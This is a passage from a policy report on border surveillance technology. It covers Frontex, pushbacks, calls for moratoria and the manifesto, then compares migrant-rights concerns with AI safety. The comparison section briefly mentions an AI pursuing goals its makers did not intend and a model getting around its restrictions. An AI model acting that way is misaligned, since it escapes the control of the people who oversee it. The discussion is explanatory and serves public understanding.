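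The charge that companies invented the problem is the weakest, because Prevention Through Deterrence began in 1994, before Palantir or Anduril existed. Governments wanted to stop people crossing and looked for tools to do it. Firms may well have made that policy cheaper, more ambitious and harder to abandon, but responsibility for it starts with the state.

The secrecy charge is stronger, but too broad. The price and purpose of a large American contract are often public, but outsiders rarely learn how often a tower misses a person in trouble or how often a database points agents to the wrong person.

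### Frontex

Frontex is both a customer of this industry and a border authority. In 2020 it signed drone contracts worth up to €50 million each with Airbus and Elbit, and it later commissioned a study of how border forces could use AI. Its aircraft look for boats in the central Mediterranean and report them to rescue authorities, including those in Libya.

Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics examined these flights in 2022. Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew more hours. They returned the passengers to Libya, where detained migrants commonly face torture and extortion. The researchers found no sign that the flights had lowered the death rate at sea.

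This is a correlation, and good weather could explain some of it, since more boats leave and more aircraft fly on calm days. The harm also differs from the one in Arizona, because the worry at sea is that effective surveillance delivers people to the forces they are fleeing.

Frontex answers that it saves lives. When its crews see a boat in distress, international law requires them to alert the responsible rescue centre, and Frontex says it cannot exclude Libya's. That is a fair reply, but it does not explain why Frontex could not also alert nearby charity rescue ships more often.

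The evidence on pushbacks is more damaging. In a pushback, authorities force people back across a border without examining their claims to protection. In 2022 the EU's anti-fraud office found that Frontex managers had withheld information about suspected pushbacks in Greece from the agency's own rights staff. Frontex had also moved a surveillance plane away from the Aegean, where its crew might have seen more pushbacks. The agency's director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned that April. Frontex called these actions "practices of the past". It now points to its independent fundamental rights officer and a team of more than 40 monitors, who can visit operations and report violations. They can advise the director to suspend an operation but cannot stop one themselves.

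In January 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal information, reprimanded Frontex over data transfers to Europol, the EU's police agency. Frontex had interviewed people who had just crossed a border and passed on what they said about suspected smugglers without checking whether each transfer was strictly necessary. It stopped the practice in 2023, after the supervisor raised the problem. Someone named in such an interview could have become a suspect in a police database without knowing it.

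For years Frontex's best defence in court was that member states run the operations and so bear the responsibility. In 2023 a Syrian family lost a claim for damages on roughly that ground. Greece and Frontex had flown them to Turkey in 2016, although they had asked for asylum. Alaa Hamoudi, also Syrian, says Greek officers set him adrift in 2020 while a Frontex plane flew overhead. He lost his case because the court found his evidence insufficient.

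In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions and sent the cases back to the lower court. It held that Frontex has its own duty to protect fundamental rights on joint return flights, and that courts cannot demand full proof from victims of pushbacks, who can rarely collect it. The court did not find Frontex liable, but its rulings made it much harder for the agency to avoid the question of its own responsibility by blaming Greece.

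The question of Frontex's responsibility for harm is becoming more important because the agency is likely to grow. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wants to triple its standing corps to 30,000 officers, and the Commission put a revision of the agency's mandate on its agenda for 2026. Frontex can reasonably say that it acts within the mandate lawmakers give it, so the new mandate is the obvious place to settle what the agency must do when its aircraft detect a pushback, and who can order an operation to stop.

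## What does the Monitor demand, and how does that compare with AI safety?

The manifesto that the Monitor's fellows drafted in Nairobi is the only list of demands made on behalf of the Monitor as a whole, but it is also the least specific. The precise demands come from Molnar, her co-authors and UN bodies. Most of these are for a moratorium, which, unlike a ban, ends once states meet certain conditions.

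### The calls for a halt

The first call came from Tendayi Achiume, the UN's independent expert on racism. Her report, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2020), asked for an "immediate moratorium on the procurement, sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology" in border and immigration enforcement. It is dated 10 November 2020, the day the Monitor launched, and credits the Monitor as one of the hosts of the expert meetings that informed it. Achiume also asked for compulsory impact assessments before any system is used, and said that some technology would need an outright ban. Her post allowed her to recommend these measures but not to require them.

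In *Digital Border Governance*, a study with the UN human rights office, Lorna McGregor and Molnar (2023) said states should ban lie detectors and other emotion recognition, and refrain from identifying people remotely by their biometrics at borders. They did not attempt a full list of such tools because too little is known about what states use. They also cited the UN office's 2021 call for moratoria on surveillance systems.

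McGregor and Molnar recommended pausing and reviewing tools already in use, but it is unclear what would trigger a pause. In one passage, they wrote that states should stop using tools that the states themselves find to present potential or actual harm. In another, they wrote that states should stop using any technology "which is alleged to produce human rights harms". The second version would halt nearly every technology this report has described, since critics have alleged harm in almost every case.

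In *From Surveillance to Empowerment*, Ghezelbash and Molnar (2025) later called for a halt to the algorithms that help decide which migrants to put under electronic surveillance. In August 2026, Molnar called in her own name for a broader moratorium.

| Call | What would stop | What would lift the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Achiume, 2020 | Purchase, sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology at borders | Human rights checks, independent oversight, strict privacy laws and full transparency |
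| UN human rights office, 2021 | Sale and use of surveillance systems, such as hacking tools and biometric identification in public places | Adequate human rights safeguards |
| McGregor and Molnar, 2023 | Tools already in use that may harm human rights | Meaningful mitigation of the harm and compliance with human rights law |
| Ghezelbash and Molnar, 2025 | Algorithmic risk assessments for imposing surveillance | Ongoing safeguards that ensure transparency, accuracy, accountability and no bias |
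| Molnar, 2026 | Border technologies that contravene human rights principles | She does not say |

The 2025 condition may be impossible to meet in full. Statisticians have shown that a risk score usually cannot satisfy every common definition of fairness at once, so a government could work on bias for years and still fall short on one of them. Molnar's 2026 version has a different problem. A ban seems more fitting than a moratorium for a tool known to violate human rights, and where this is not yet known, she doesn't say who should decide.

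Her other two demands from August 2026 are easier to carry out, because a ministry could write both into its next contract. She wants open procurement and an end to the trade secrecy that lets vendors hide error rates from the people those errors harm. McGregor and Molnar had already proposed that oversight bodies should be able to inspect a system regardless of the vendor's commercial interests, and to order its suspension. Frontex's rights monitors, by contrast, can only advise.

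No state appears to have adopted any of these moratoria, though governments have dropped individual tools, as Britain did with its visa algorithm.

The UN human rights office has also been drafting guidance on digital borders. Verfassungsblog's *Human Rights and Digital Border Governance* (2025) called it "forthcoming" on 9 December 2025, and there is no sign of a published version a year later. According to Verfassungsblog, the guidance says states should not deploy AI systems unless they can show that the systems reduce the risks and comply with human rights law. That would put the burden of proof on governments, as McGregor and Molnar wanted.

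The office published a general report on human rights and AI on 18 June 2026, the date given in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. It covers border control along with welfare, policing and other state uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. This report is separate from the border guidance.

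### The manifesto

According to Molnar's February 2026 summary, the manifesto's ten principles include that migration is universal and not a crime, and that people should be able to refuse harmful technology. They also include demands for binding safeguards, privacy and accessibility, and opposition to experiments on marginalised people. Some of the principles would be unusual in a policy paper, such as teaching communities to repair devices to reduce waste.

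The manifesto is milder on automated decisions than the moratorium calls are. According to Molnar's summary, it calls for minimising them in places like borders and refugee camps rather than ending them. It sets no deadlines and names no tools, but openDemocracy explains that its drafters did not intend it as a set of technical recommendations. They published it online for other people with experience of migration or occupation to dispute and rewrite. The manifesto is therefore a good record of what the fellows value, but an official looking for something to implement would get more from the 2023 study.

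### Reform or refusal?

Molnar wrote in August 2026 that "reformist approaches will ultimately fail" unless people confront the logic behind borders. She sees migration from former colonies as partial redress for what empires took, and border technology as a way to refuse that redress. Yet eleven months earlier, she and Ghezelbash had published ten principles for using technology responsibly in alternatives to detention, which let people live in the community while the state decides their case.

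The 2025 report drew on consultations with 158 people across eight regions, including people with lived experience, academics and staff of NGOs and international organisations. The total does not show how many had ever been detained. The report argues that GPS ankle monitors and tracking apps are often detention in another form. It treats check-in apps as more acceptable, preferably without face or voice recognition, and supports services that help people follow their case or find a lawyer.

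The report is less of a compromise than its title suggests. Napolitano, who worked on it, wrote in *Rethinking tech in alternatives to detention* in June 2026 that surveillance tools will generally fail the report's principles, and that the work is a step towards ending immigration detention altogether.

One of the principles, that a tool must reduce detention rather than expand it, also helps distinguish useful reforms from harmful ones. An app that gets 1,000 people out of cells meets this test, but the same app fails it if the government gives it to 1,000 people who would never have been locked up.

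Molnar's two positions are compatible, and neither is new. Achiume wrote in 2020 that states could not undo the discriminatory effects of digital borders without a fundamental change in their politics, but still made detailed recommendations. McGregor and Molnar likewise called safeguards insufficient unless states also address why the tools are spreading.

If no safeguard can make border technology acceptable while borders stay as they are, then no safeguard can end the moratorium, so it is really a ban. A government that suspects this has little reason to negotiate. Molnar could reply that publishing error rates would help people now, whatever happens to borders later. That seems right, but it would mean that at least one reform can do some good without confronting the logic of borders.

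### Who gets a say?

Molnar calls involving affected communities "a condition of legitimacy" for migration technology. Achiume wanted the UN's refugee and migration agencies to give migrants a part in decisions about adopting, using and reviewing these tools, which goes further than consulting them.

Napolitano adds the practical argument that people trust and use a tool more readily when people like them helped to design it, especially if earlier systems coerced them. Local designers are also more likely to plan for weak internet connections, or for users who need spoken instructions because they cannot read well.

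Consultation can make a harmful system look respectable. A ministry that has already decided to use ankle monitors could invite refugees to discuss the strap, then announce that it had worked with the community. Molnar warns against treating participation as a formality.

McGregor and Molnar say the state must be willing not to buy the technology, which is a better safeguard than a warning. They also want independent bodies to collect people's views anonymously, because someone with a pending asylum claim may be afraid to criticise the ministry that will decide it. They doubt that consent means much when power is so unequal, since a refugee who must scan her iris to get food has not really agreed to the scan.

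It is harder to say how far a right to refuse should go. A person has a strong claim to refuse a face scan when they can prove their identity another way. It is less clear that people seeking entry should have a collective veto over how a state checks them, since an elected government also answers to its voters. People on the move also won't always agree, because someone who has waited two years for a decision may welcome automation that another applicant fears.

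### Two ideas of what goes wrong

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from very capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Like the Monitor, its campaigners have called for halts, want outsiders to inspect systems, and distrust companies that ask to regulate themselves.

The Monitor and the AI safety literature differ over where the danger lies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two ways the safety literature expects AI might cause human extinction. One is accident or misuse, for example if someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. The other, which gets more attention, is an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The paper compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could no longer eat.

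Molnar worries about systems that work as their makers intend, as the Eurodac database did in Negasi's case. A safety engineer would consider it progress if such a system matched its operator's aims more closely, but on Molnar's view this could make the system more dangerous.

Misuse is closer to her concern, although those scenarios usually involve a malicious individual or group, while she is concerned with a ministry that has a budget and a legal mandate. The distinction is not absolute. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write about preparing for superintelligence, include AI-enabled autocracy among its dangers, which Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*.

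To illustrate the difference, suppose 100,000 eligible people apply for a visa and a risk score wrongly flags 5,000 of them. A better model reduces that number to 1,000.

A safety researcher would probably welcome the improvement but want to know how the model achieved it. The model may have learned to copy past officers' decisions instead of judging eligibility, and it could then fail when applicants or rules change. The researcher would also ask whether officers can still overrule it. But a model that only scores visa applications can't escape human control, so many people in the field would consider it outside their work until a far more capable system was running the whole visa office.

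The Monitor would first ask who the 1,000 wrongly flagged applicants are. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants come from one country, and the old model wrongly flagged 5 percent of every nationality, which is 500 people from that country. If 800 of the new model's 1,000 mistakes affect this group, its members are worse off than before, even though total errors have fallen by four-fifths. The Monitor would also ask whether those applicants know about the flag and can challenge it.

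Success could also lead the ministry to use the score more widely. If it extends the better model to 600,000 eligible applicants, the same 1 percent error rate would produce 6,000 wrong flags, more than the old model produced.

Molnar would object even to a model that made no errors, because it would still apply visa rules she opposes. Safety researchers have no answer to that objection and don't claim to have one. A better model cannot settle the political question of whether a country should admit more people.

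The halts proposed in the two fields also differ in length. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Under Achiume's moratorium, which has no fixed length, states would stop both buyers and sellers until independent oversight was in place.

An AI company might also choose to pause training and fix the problem if one of its models got around its restrictions, because that model would threaten the company too. A border agency whose towers detect people as intended sees nothing to fix, so someone outside the agency would probably have to stop it.

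### Does talk of extinction distract from the border?

Some critics of AI safety, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, argue that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Neither the Monitor nor Molnar appears to have published a position on existential risk, and there is no good reason to assume that Molnar agrees with Hanna and Bender.

Her own complaint about misplaced attention, made in August 2026, is instead that people discussing policy in Washington and Brussels avoid the deaths at borders and prefer to talk about risk assessments, safeguards and bias audits. Those topics mostly belong to AI ethics, the field that studies harms from AI in present use.

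The best test of the distraction argument is a set of three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed participants five headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

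The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

The one sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third study, with 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and not statistically significant.

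*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. That goes too far, because a reader can rate two dangers as serious even if a foundation that funds work on one has less money left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

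Swoboda and colleagues looked at institutions and broke the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They judged the argument "largely unsupported". California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some distraction is possible, since a measure such as cleaning biased training data may do little to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so they are not all neutral, but their examples are easy to check.

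Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but reject a way of calculating that lets those risks override everything else. If a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would count as saving a million lives, more than any programme to prevent deaths in the Arizona desert could save. Müller and Spielkamp reply that nobody really knows such probabilities, and that large numbers should not outweigh one person's rights.

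This is a good objection to one kind of argument for AI safety, but not to all of them. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can make the case by considering only people alive today.

The distraction argument looks weak for border technology. Achiume called for a moratorium in 2020, more than two years before extinction became a common subject in AI policy, and governments did not act then either. Molnar attributes the AI Act's gaps at the border to European politics turning against migrants, which accounts for the neglect without AI safety playing a part.

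People on the move may face stronger competition for attention from other present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about jobs, relationships and mental health. The leading worries in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also included bias, misinformation and job losses. Voters can imagine these harms happening to themselves, but few expect to cross a desert to avoid a surveillance tower. Even a public that cared only about present harms might therefore not care much about harms from border technology.
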